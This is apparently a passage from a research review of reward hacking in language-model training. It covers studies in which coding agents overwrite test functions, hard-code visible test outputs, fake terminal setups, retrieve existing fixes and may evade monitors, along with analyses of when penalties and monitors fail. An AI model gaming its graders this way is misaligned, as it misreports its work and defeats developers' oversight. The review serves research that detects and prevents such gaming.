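The claim is that gaming requires both a weak grader and a hard task, so a full test would vary grader strength and task difficulty together. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) comes closest to such a test, although it used mathematics with reference answers rather than rubrics.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each problem eight times. Problems it solved once or twice formed a hard set (average solve rate 17%), and problems it solved five to seven times formed an easy set (average 76%). The model was then trained on each set against four judges, with three runs for every combination. Three of the judges accepted some meaningless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The fourth, a small version of xVerify, accepted each of the 14 tested tricks on at most 0.4% of problems.

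The results follow the pattern the claim predicts. The policy learned to exploit the weak judges in seven of nine runs on hard problems and in none of nine on easy ones. It never exploited the strong judge on either set.

The weak judges accepted the tricks equally often on hard and easy problems, so the difference between the two sets came from the other answers in each group. Early in training, the weak judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore stood out more in its group on hard problems, where it got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones.

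Lyu and colleagues could also predict which trick the policy would exploit first by calculating each trick's exposure, which is the share of the policy's answers that use the trick multiplied by the judge's chance of accepting it. If 4% of answers use a trick and the judge accepts it a quarter of the time, a training step with 256 answers contains about 2.6 rewarded uses. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, including runs with additional judges, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

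Their predictions of whether a policy would exploit a trick at all improved further when they compared the trick's acceptance rate with that of the policy's ordinary answers. This comparison measures the same inequality between gaming and honest work, but before training.

Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a grader both more accurate and easier to exploit. The fine-tuned grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. In the new runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader three times out of three and the original once. A grader's risk of being exploited therefore also depends on what the policy happens to write, rather than on how capable the policy is.

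The researchers made the tricks artificially common by adding examples to the policy's preparatory training, because only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled answers used any of them. In the main runs, these examples replaced about a quarter of the preparatory data. Without them, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exploitation also occurred in six further runs that replaced only 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again predicted the winning trick in each. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and all the results are for a single small policy.

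The combined effect of grader strength and task difficulty is still untested for rubric graders. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, both graders gave more undeserved credit in science than in medicine, but GPT-4o-mini was also the less accurate grader in science, and the researchers did not measure which field was harder for the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a rubric grader and locates the training step at which a policy begins to exploit them, a method that would suit such a test. A full test would sort prompts by how often the policy meets their criteria honestly, then train on each group under a weak and a strong grader. It would also need policies that are clearly more capable than the grader, because the crossed experiments so far have used small policies and graders that were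 mostly at least as capable.

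## Training coding agents on tests that can be gamed

Policies trained against rubric graders mostly drifted towards vague or padded answers. Gaming software tests can be more abrupt, because an exploit is often a distinct trick that passes every time. Researchers can therefore see when a policy first uses the trick and how fast it spreads.

### From one answer in a thousand to four in five

*Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. Code in the model's answer could replace the function that ran the tests, a flaw that developers could easily introduce by accident. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it.

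An answer counted as gamed if it failed the real tests and passed only the model's own substitute for them. The real tests matched the problem description, unlike those in *ImpossibleBench*, so a correct program always earned full marks and the model never had to choose between conflicting instructions.

Before training, the model gamed or tried to game 0.09% of its answers. In every run, gamed answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model gamed 79% of its answers to new problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem and replaced the function anyway. The function's name varied across the new problems, so the model had not simply memorised one name. With the same training but without the flaw, the rate stayed at about 0%.

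A more detailed prompt, which explained that the function raises an error whenever a test fails, lowered the final rate to about 21%. The researchers tried it in only one run, but the drop means that some of the gaming in the main runs could have happened because the prompt left the function's purpose unclear.

The exploit took over even though the model already solved about 20% of the training problems. At first, a training step with 256 answers contained about 50 correct programs, while an attempt to game, at a rate of 0.09%, would turn up only once every four steps. But a 20% average can include many problems that the model hardly ever solved. On those, a gamed answer was often the only pass in its group and so got a very large advantage. The exploit also worked unchanged on all 992 problems, so each success made it more likely on every other problem, whereas a correct program for one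 problem helps much less with the next.

The researchers report that the problems had to be fairly hard for gaming to appear in a reasonable number of steps. *From Rebound to Remedy* tests this directly, with a similar flaw and two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. With easy and medium problems in place of medium and hard ones, Phi-4-mini gave up gaming after its first attempts failed and kept solving the problems honestly. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, went back to gaming.

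Easy problems differ from hard ones in more than their solve rate. The researchers therefore also kept the problems and the exploit the same and limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, from 50 of the 256 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models switched to gaming. This is good evidence that scarce honest reward drives gaming in training, because the limit reduced how much correct answers affected learning without making the policy less able to solve the problems.

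### What an imperfect penalty leaves

*Steering RL Training* then kept the flaw and added a monitor that flagged gamed answers. Flagged answers either lost 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing, or were left out of the update, which the paper calls screening. With a perfect monitor, the final gaming rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. In both cases the policy became better at programming than the one trained without the flaw, which the researchers could not explain.

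Penalties from imperfect monitors often worked too. One monitor, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity), was only 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it eliminated gaming in every run. Another monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, judged only about half of the answers correctly but caught 85% to 95% of the gamed ones. Its penalties gave some protection, but they also fell on many honest answers, so the policy learned less programming.

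Most runs ended with either no gaming or a gaming rate of 40% to 60%, and each set-up had only three runs. Gaming passed 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties.

In the failed penalty run, the monitor was right 90% of the time. A gamed answer that it caught kept only the 0.5 points for formatting, while one that slipped through earned 3.5. On average, gaming earned

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

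which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. By step 100, about a fifth of all answers were gamed.

A penalty equal to the reward for passing works like a stronger grader. If the monitor catches a share $c$ of gamed answers, the exploit's chance of earning the reward falls from 1 to $1-c$. Gaming still earns more on average than an honest attempt on every problem with a solve rate below $1-c$, here 10%, and false alarms on honest answers would raise that threshold. If the penalty $P$ is larger than the reward $R$, gaming can earn less than honest failure, which happens when $cP > R$. With a penalty of 4 points instead of 3, the monitor would need to catch more than 75% of gamed answers. The researchers also suggest this figure, but they warn that heavier penalties would do more harm when they hit honest answers.

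Screening can also fail when it discards many answers, because correct ones are then rare in the small batch that is left and the few gamed answers that slip through have a large influence. In one run, the average answer grew to over 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), and Claude Haiku, which was bad at judging long answers, came to flag nearly everything. Almost all the remaining answers were gamed. The policy may have been learning to evade the monitor, but the researchers saw this in too few runs to be sure.

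Penalties should be more effective where honest work often passes, and *Countdown-Code* offers some support. Its arithmetic puzzles were easy enough for a Qwen model to reach a true score of about 0.78 in the best run. A correct answer earned 1, and the smallest penalty lowered the reward for a gamed pass only to 0.75, still far more than a failure earned. Yet this penalty and two larger ones all brought gaming below 20%. On the harder LeetCode problems in *From Rebound to Remedy*, Phi-4-mini still gamed 31.6% of its answers despite penalties from a language-model judge. The exact detector in *Countdown-Code* probably also helped, since it caught every change to the files.

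### Suspicious behavior in real repairs

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team looked for gaming by agents that repair real software projects. The team had already hardened the environments by deleting each project's history after the original fix and cutting off internet access for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then searched the records of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts for seven kinds of suspicious behavior. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

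| Behavior | Share of attempts (%) | Attempts that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Changing the tests or their expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

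The team concludes that hardening reduced the advantage of tampering with the tests, while retrieving a solution was still advantageous. The figures fit this conclusion but do not establish it, because agents chose when to tamper or retrieve a solution. An agent that is stuck has more reason to tamper. Suppose an agent passes 10% of the tasks on which it gets stuck, and tampering raises this to 45%. Tampering then more than quadruples its chance of passing, but the pass rate among tampered attempts is still well below the average of 60%.

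The high pass rate for retrieved solutions has a similar problem. The review counted an attempt as retrieval when the agent obtained an actual fix, and it classified searches for information about the fix separately. The category therefore overrepresents successful searches. Projects with an easily found fix may also have had easier bugs. Even so, 28% of the retrieval attempts failed. The team had confirmed that the human fix for each task passes, so some agents must have retrieved a solution without applying it properly.

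Some of the behavior may also have been innocent. In one of the team's examples of tampering, an agent wrote a new test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers routinely do. All the correlations between behavior and passing were weak, with none above 0.11 in absolute value. A cleaner study would compare several attempts at the same task, or block one kind of behavior at random and measure how many attempts still passed.

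### Monitoring the whole attempt

Removing leaks from an environment in advance cannot stop every agent that goes looking for a solution, so the Qwen team added a monitor to the training. It checked the commands, network requests, file edits and final code of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns, and penalised the steps that matched. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent examined recent attempts, especially those that had passed or had triggered the monitor. If a new trick kept recurring, the team added it to the list.

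Averaged over three collections of repair tasks, the share of attempts that passed by suspicious means fell from 28.6% without the monitor to 0.6% with it. Clean passes, which did not trigger the monitor, rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The combined pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that gamed more. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training even while clean passes dropped sharply.

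The rise in clean passes does not measure the gain in skill. The policy had trained against the same monitor that was used to judge which passes were clean, so a trick the monitor missed would count as clean. The model trained without the monitor probably gamed some tasks it could have solved. If so, part of the 20-point rise came from a change in how the model passed rather than in what it could do. Held-out tests in an environment with no route to the solutions would separate these possibilities.

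The team also compared graders for web pages. Two judged pages from screenshots, source code or both, and policies trained against them wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. A third used each page in a browser, clicking and filling in forms, and judged what happened. Policies trained against it scored higher on test tasks, and their answers stayed about the same length. This supports the prediction about grader strength, since policies could no longer earn credit for features that appeared in the code but did not work.

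### Whether a fixed grader can last

The Qwen team cites these runs as part of its argument that no fixed grader stays adequate. The runs show that a regularly updated monitor is much better than none. But the team did not test a monitor with a fixed list of patterns, so the runs do not show how much the updates contributed.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. The theorem applies equally to weak and strong policies, so it gives no reason to expect a grader to get worse during training. It also allows for a grader that rejects every program it cannot verify, which would reject some correct programs but never accept a wrong one.

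Production training gives better support for the conclusion. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its coding model. When the model began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones. In some, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a working project. As the model became more skilled, it found increasingly sophisticated workarounds, and in two cases it reconstructed missing information from cached or compiled files. Cursor's monitoring agents found these cases, but the company gives no figures for how often they occurred.

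Replacing solved tasks with harder ones helps explain how better models can game more, even though they have less need to. If developers keep doing this during training, the solve rate stays roughly constant while the model becomes able to use exploits that were once beyond it. A grader that was adequate at the start of the run may well be inadequate by the end.

*Kevin* reports a smaller case. On one set of tasks, the larger of its two models rewrote only trivial operations and used the standard library for the slow ones it was meant to rewrite. The developers responded by giving no reward to any answer that used the library's functions.

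The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several protections against gaming in a more recent run. The developers tested each patch in a separate environment and removed later changes from the project's history. A judge model then examined every pass, and those it classified as gamed earned no reward. This amounts to a penalty equal to the reward, so gaming that the judge missed would still have earned more than an honest failure. Other judges compared groups of attempts to find suspicious passes and broken tasks, which helped the developers repair the graders during training.

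Developers can also build graders from newer models. The Qwen team had agents inspect up to four versions of a program and pick the best, then compared their choices with the results of the project's own tests. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 67% for its successor, Qwen 3.7 Plus, and 70% for Claude Opus 4.7. The improvement is small, and the results for Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about ten points between runs. A policy that improves quickly could outpace such graders.

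### Runs in which gaming hardly appeared

Training with a flawed grader does not always teach a model to game it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with a grader that accepts it. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, including second attempts with feedback. The models learned to game the graders very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

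The true rate of gaming was even lower than the measurements suggested. EleutherAI scored each answer with both a weak and a secure grader and treated the difference as a sign of gaming. In one run, the difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. *Steering RL Training* largely avoided this error because it counted an answer as gamed only if the model wrote its own test function.

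Model size does not explain the contrast, and model family is not enough to explain it either. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Qwen3-4B ended up gaming 79.0% of its answers under the flaw and Qwen3-8B 75.2%, but EleutherAI saw little gaming from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family.

Difficulty may be part of the explanation. In EleutherAI's run, reward rose much faster than gaming, so the policy had plenty of passes to learn from that didn't involve gaming. Phi-4-mini was in the same situation on easier problems, and there it did not learn to game the tests. But without solve rates for EleutherAI's problems, it is unclear whether they were easier for the models than the LeetCode problems were.

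The exploits differed more clearly. In *Steering RL Training*, a single trick worked on every problem, and the prompt named the function the model had to replace. At the starting rate of 0.09%, the first 80 steps would contain about 18 attempts, all of which could reinforce the same behavior. EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit would each apply to about 29 problems if they were evenly spread. Eighteen attempts would average less than one per type, and success with one type would not necessarily help with another. Some of these exploits were also hard to carry out.

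Discoverability therefore seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect. EleutherAI also tried different mixes of exploits without getting much gaming, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Another experiment suggests that models also differ in how readily they use the exploits they can find. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still succeeded in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did in fewer than 5%.

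### Supplying the missing knowledge

If discovery is the obstacle to gaming the tests, telling the policy about an exploit should remove that obstacle. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on difficult programming problems with three exploits available. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In others, the model's only information about the exploits came from about 70,000 artificial documents used in earlier training.

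All four models learned to game the reward when the description was in the prompt. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models did, although tests showed that the two GPT-OSS models had learned about the exploits from the documents. A model can evidently know about an exploit without trying it often enough for training to reinforce it.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, got similar results with four other open models on hard competition problems. All four learned to game the tests, whether the exploits were described in the prompt or in earlier documents. The researchers used a stricter grader, which blocked the three known exploits, only to check the answers. When the prompt described the exploits, the share of answers that passed this grader stayed near zero, so the models had almost no honest successes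 to learn from.

GPT-OSS 120B can also discover exploits without being given a description of them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained it and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of flawed coding environments, with tasks ordered to encourage exploration. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, although Kimi never found any in one environment.

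| Experiment | Models | What could lead them to an exploit | Did they learn to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Name of the test function in the prompt | Yes |
| EleutherAI | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Disguised hints to 26 types | Slowly or not at all |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B | Earlier documents | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Earlier documents | No |
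| Golechha and colleagues | All four | Description in the prompt | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 14B | Description in the prompt or earlier documents | Yes |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Sequence of tasks that encouraged exploration | Yes |

The results for GPT-OSS 120B are the most informative because the same model learned to game the tests in one set of environments but not in another, so its size and earlier training did not decide the outcome on their own. The two projects also differed in their tasks and training methods, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of how easily the model could find an exploit. But within the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, moving the description into the prompt was enough for the model to learn gaming when it otherwise had not.

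Forbidding an exploit has a limited effect once training has begun to reward it. Hu and colleagues found that prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced gaming but did not prevent it. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded ban partway through training, gaming dropped for a while and then recovered. Khursheed and colleagues, who used some of the same environments, found that teaching a model rules or values beforehand did not prevent it from learning to game either. The instructions that greatly reduced gaming in tests of finished models may therefore offer less protection during training, when the reward continues to reinforce gaming.

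Policies can also accidentally learn an exploit from examples written by another model. In *Countdown-Code*, the examples that made some policies start gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution. The researchers had kept every example that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, which left in the few gamed ones. When they removed the gamed examples before training a Qwen model, its rate of gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the grader still had the same flaw.

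## Audits of the graders in use

In most of these training runs, researchers had planted the grader's flaw or knew about it beforehand. In an audit, researchers look for wrong answers accepted by a grader that developers already use. Audits can also show whether graders get weaker as tasks get larger, which would be a second reason for more gaming on harder tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that human developers had screened for quality. For each sampled task, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that would pass the project's tests but behave incorrectly. Two further rounds used the logs of failed attempts to guide new ones.

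The tests accepted at least one of these patches on 14 of 49 tasks (29%). The first round exposed nine of these 14 and later rounds exposed the other five, so the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. The whole search cost about $6 in model use.

Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of several thousand coding tasks for training agents, and used one wrong patch per task. Sixteen tasks gave a usable result, and the tests accepted the wrong patch on four of them (25%). Both samples are small, and a standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym.

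Rajan suggests reading the first figure as a minimum for the whole benchmark. A better attacker would surely find more weak tests, but all 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects (Django and Astropy), and the other ten may have better or worse tests. The method also relies on Claude having written a wrong patch, because it counts any patch that passes as an exploit, even one that accidentally kept the right behavior.

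### Higher pass rates on weakly tested tasks

Rajan then looked at whether models benefit from the weak tests, using public results for 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On average, the pass rate was 25.6 percentage points higher on the 14 weakly tested tasks than on the other 35. The weakly tested tasks might have been easier, which could explain some of this difference, so Rajan compared tasks with the same difficulty rating, which human developers had assigned before any model attempted them. A difference of 14.1 points remained (interval 11.8 to 16.5), and 123 of the 134 submissions showed it.

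Human ratings of difficulty are a better control than the models' own solve rates. Weak tests accept wrong patches, which raises the measured solve rate and makes the task look easier than it is. Adjusting for the solve rate would therefore remove part of the effect Rajan wanted to measure.

The drop from 25.6 to 14.1 points suggests that the weakly tested tasks were mostly ones developers had rated easier. So in this sample, tests did not get weaker as repairs got harder, although 14 tasks are too few to establish the opposite trend.

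The interval around the 14.1 points is much too narrow because it is calculated as if the 134 submissions were independent, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If a few of the 14 tasks are easy for models in a way that the human ratings don't reflect, nearly every submission will do better on them. If pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, splitting the tasks at random into groups of 14 and 35 would produce a difference with a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 14 could easily be chance.

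Even a reliable gap would not show that models meant to cheat. The public results record only passes and failures, so they don't show which passing patches were wrong. A wrong patch may also be an honest mistake, like the calendar code that treats every fourth year as a leap year. Rajan cites more direct evidence of wrong passes from *SWE-ABS*, which strengthened the benchmark's tests and rejected 19.7% of the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Researchers would have to examine how the agents produced those patches to find out how many were gamed.

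### Repairs that reject correct code

Fixing weak tests automatically can make a grader reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write additional tests for 11 of the flawed tasks and a judge model decide whether each new test would catch the wrong patch. The judge approved the repairs on 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran the generated tests on the correct human fix, the fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. One test required Django's `escape` function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, the opposite of what the function does.

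A test that fails on the human fix would make the grader reject correct work. This lowers the expected reward for honest work, so a careless repair could make gaming more attractive. Rajan therefore discarded every such test and asked the model for replacements. This repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, compared with 3 when the model got no second chance. However, Rajan relied on the judge's opinion to decide whether a surviving test would catch the wrong patch, rather than running the patch against the test.

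### Terminal tasks

Developers also train and test agents on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to pass 1,860 such tasks without doing them. The models could not read the graders' code, but they found exploits in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. A judge model separated exploits from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 gamed tasks by hand.

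One task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the expected name, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints them. Another task required writing a script that diagnoses failing disks. The model's script ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on file names such as "failing_hdd".

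These models were told to cheat, so the audit measures how weak the graders are and doesn't show how often models would game them unprompted.

### Repairs by a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a weaker model can protect graders from stronger models. They had GPT-5.6 Luna repair the graders of 102 Terminal Bench tasks. First, they automatically moved each grader into its own sandbox, so that the agent could no longer edit it, and copied across only the files the grader needed to inspect.

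Luna then alternated between attacking and repairing for up to 15 rounds. To attack, it read the grader's code and looked for an exploit. To repair, it changed the grader or narrowed the list of files to copy. A repair took effect only if a review found no important check missing, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded.

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model. The last three columns give the share of attempts in which it gamed the grader when told to.

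| State of the graders | Honest attempts that pass (%) | No help (%) | Given published exploits (%) | Given the grader's code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After Luna's repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

The separate sandbox blocked most of the published exploits but did little to stop a model that could read the grader's code. The repairs helped more against such a model, though later rounds helped less. Opus 5's success rate when it could read the code fell from 96% to 77% in the first two rounds of repairs and from 67% to 63% in the last five.

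Repeated attacks exposed flaws in the repairs. In one task, a fix to the Astropy project, the attacker disabled the library function that the grader used to compare results. Luna wrote a new comparison function. When the next attack overwrote it, Luna moved the comparison into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases or stopped the program before the tests had finished. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to game the final version, even with the grader's code. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that Luna had repaired only once, after studying a batch of attacks.

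It is unclear which column best predicts behavior in training. A policy usually can't read its grader's code, but over a long run it could discover much of what it would have learned from the code, so the 12% may be too optimistic as a guide to training.

The checks on each repair were essential to keep the graders from rejecting correct work. Without any of them, Opus 5's success rate with the code was lower still, at 57.5%, but its honest pass rate fell to 71.2%.

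The researchers repeated the experiment on two other collections of tasks. In KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors, Opus 5 no longer found any exploit without help, but it still gamed the grader in 81% of attempts when it could read the code. The repairs were less effective on SETA, whose tasks are generated automatically. Opus 5 still gamed those graders in 35% of attempts without help, down from 90%. The SETA result matters for training because developers need far more tasks than people can write.

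These results come from tasks that are easy for the models involved. The researchers kept only tasks that Luna could solve, and Opus 5 solved over 90% of them honestly. The claim that gaming pays on hard tasks is mainly about problems with much lower solve rates. Luna's method as it stands cannot accept a repair on problems Luna can't solve, because the fresh attempt would fail. Dropping the fresh attempt might be an option, but when the researchers did so, Opus 5's success rate with the code rose from 63% to 73%, while the honest pass rate stayed at about 91%. Nobody has tried this on tasks that the repairing model cannot solve.

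Thaman's hardening, which cut gaming to 0.8% of runs, looks more effective, but the models in that experiment had no instructions to cheat.

### Programs that outgrow their tests

Many of the terminal exploits rely on a quirk of a single grader. Large programs create a more general problem because their parts can interact in far more ways than anyone is likely to test.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs from written specifications. The researchers' reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a reader for JSON (a common data format), to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system.

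The agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests then check combinations of the same features. For a database, separate visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows. A held-out test might join two tables, group the rows by a column from one of them and filter the groups. The specification requires such combinations to work, and the reference program passes every test. The researchers measure the gap between the two pass rates:

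$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

Agents came close to passing all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the length of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile, the level exceeded by the worst tenth of runs, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. (The abstract gives 28, which Zhang cites.) On this trend, the 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher for the operating system than for the JSON reader. But program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

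As a program gains features, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tests needed to check each feature alone. A program with 8 features needs 8 such tests, but it has 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. With 32 features, there are 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Many of these combinations never matter, but some features have to share information. In one agent's database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find the columns that a join had added. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

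The benchmark's design probably makes the trend steeper. Tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests, and those above 25,000 lines average 54, though their programs are about nine times as long. The operating system has 36 visible tests, fewer than the JSON reader's 45. A developer who wrote more tests for bigger programs might see a smaller increase. The short tasks are also mostly in Python and the long ones nearly all in C, where mistakes are easier to make.

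### A gap without gaming

Much of the gap that Zhao and colleagues call reward hacking looks like honest failure. An agent that builds every feature but can't make them work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. The researchers write that the agent with the faulty database was not deliberately cheating. When they sorted the agents' programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, while features that didn't work together and unhandled special cases were much more common.

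The clearest exploit came from an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote looked up each program in the table and printed the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

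Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the table instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests, as the inequality between gaming and honest work predicts. Yet even if the real compiler had been the final result, *SpecBench* would have recorded a gap of 10 points.

Weaker models, as ranked by a general knowledge test, had larger gaps, which could reflect either inability or gaming. Combining features takes more skill than building them one at a time, so weaker models would have larger gaps even if they never gamed anything. Larger gaps would also fit the claim that gaming is more attractive when a task is harder, since the same task is harder for a weaker model. The breakdown by type favors inability. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose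 features didn't work together, and Zhao and colleagues report no rise in deliberate exploits.

The time limits probably contributed too. Each step of an agent's work had to finish within 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, whatever the size of the program.

Zhao and colleagues tried adding combinations of features to the visible tests. This should have closed the gap if agents were neglecting combinations only because nothing rewarded them. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They conclude that some combinations were simply hard to get right.

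*SpecBench* also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. The compiler had never been optimised against *SpecBench*'s visible tests, so it could not have gamed them, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid C code, such as a `break` statement outside a loop. Its developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs, which could not reveal this problem.

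A useful control would be to have the same agents build each program without seeing the visible tests, then run both the visible and held-out tests. Any remaining gap would reflect the difficulty of the held-out tests rather than gaming of the visible ones. Without this control, *SpecBench* is good evidence that passing tests of single features is a poorer guide to quality in larger programs, but much weaker evidence that agents game larger tasks more often.

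### Unsolved tasks are not always hard

A low solve rate can also come from a faulty grader. The Qwen team found in *The Verification Horizon* that badly specified tasks are most common among those that no attempt solves. They used an automated judge, an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests to decide whether the instructions are clear enough to follow and whether the tests match them.

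Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private discussion the agent could not read. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the instructions. Others required a spelling mistake the original programmer had made. Confirming that the human fix passes the tests doesn't catch this last problem, because the fix contains the same mistake.

An agent that can make such a repair may still never guess the misspelling. Its measured solve rate is then zero because the grader rejects correct work. The most reliable way to pass is to find the original fix or fit the code to the tests, so these tasks reward gaming much as the altered tests in *ImpossibleBench* do. If researchers sorted tasks by solve rate without removing the faulty ones, they could find the most gaming among the apparently hardest tasks even if real difficulty had no effect on gaming.

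The size of this problem is uncertain because the judge makes errors. Compared with human labels, the best version had 76% precision and 87% recall on whether the tests matched the instructions. It was more accurate on whether the instructions were clear. The judge might also misread difficult tasks and wrongly label them badly specified, which would exaggerate the link between unsolved and badly specified tasks.

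Rajan reports that OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified also found flawed tests in 59.4% of the failed tasks. Training without the tasks that the judge rejected improved the Qwen team's model on two software repair benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

### Judging research proposals

No test suite can establish whether a research proposal is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each of 92 pairs, models then had to pick the proposal that a researcher had preferred.

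The best model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the researcher 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other safety researchers would agree with the researcher an estimated 77% of the time. Almost all the other models, including strong ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range of chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

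The human figure applies only to unusually clear cases. The benchmark includes a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and scored them at least two points apart. Before discussion, and without selection for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs written for the same question. The 77% also comes from an indirect method, which often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% when a single additional researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

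A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models did little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, so the benchmark may underestimate what a better-equipped model could do.

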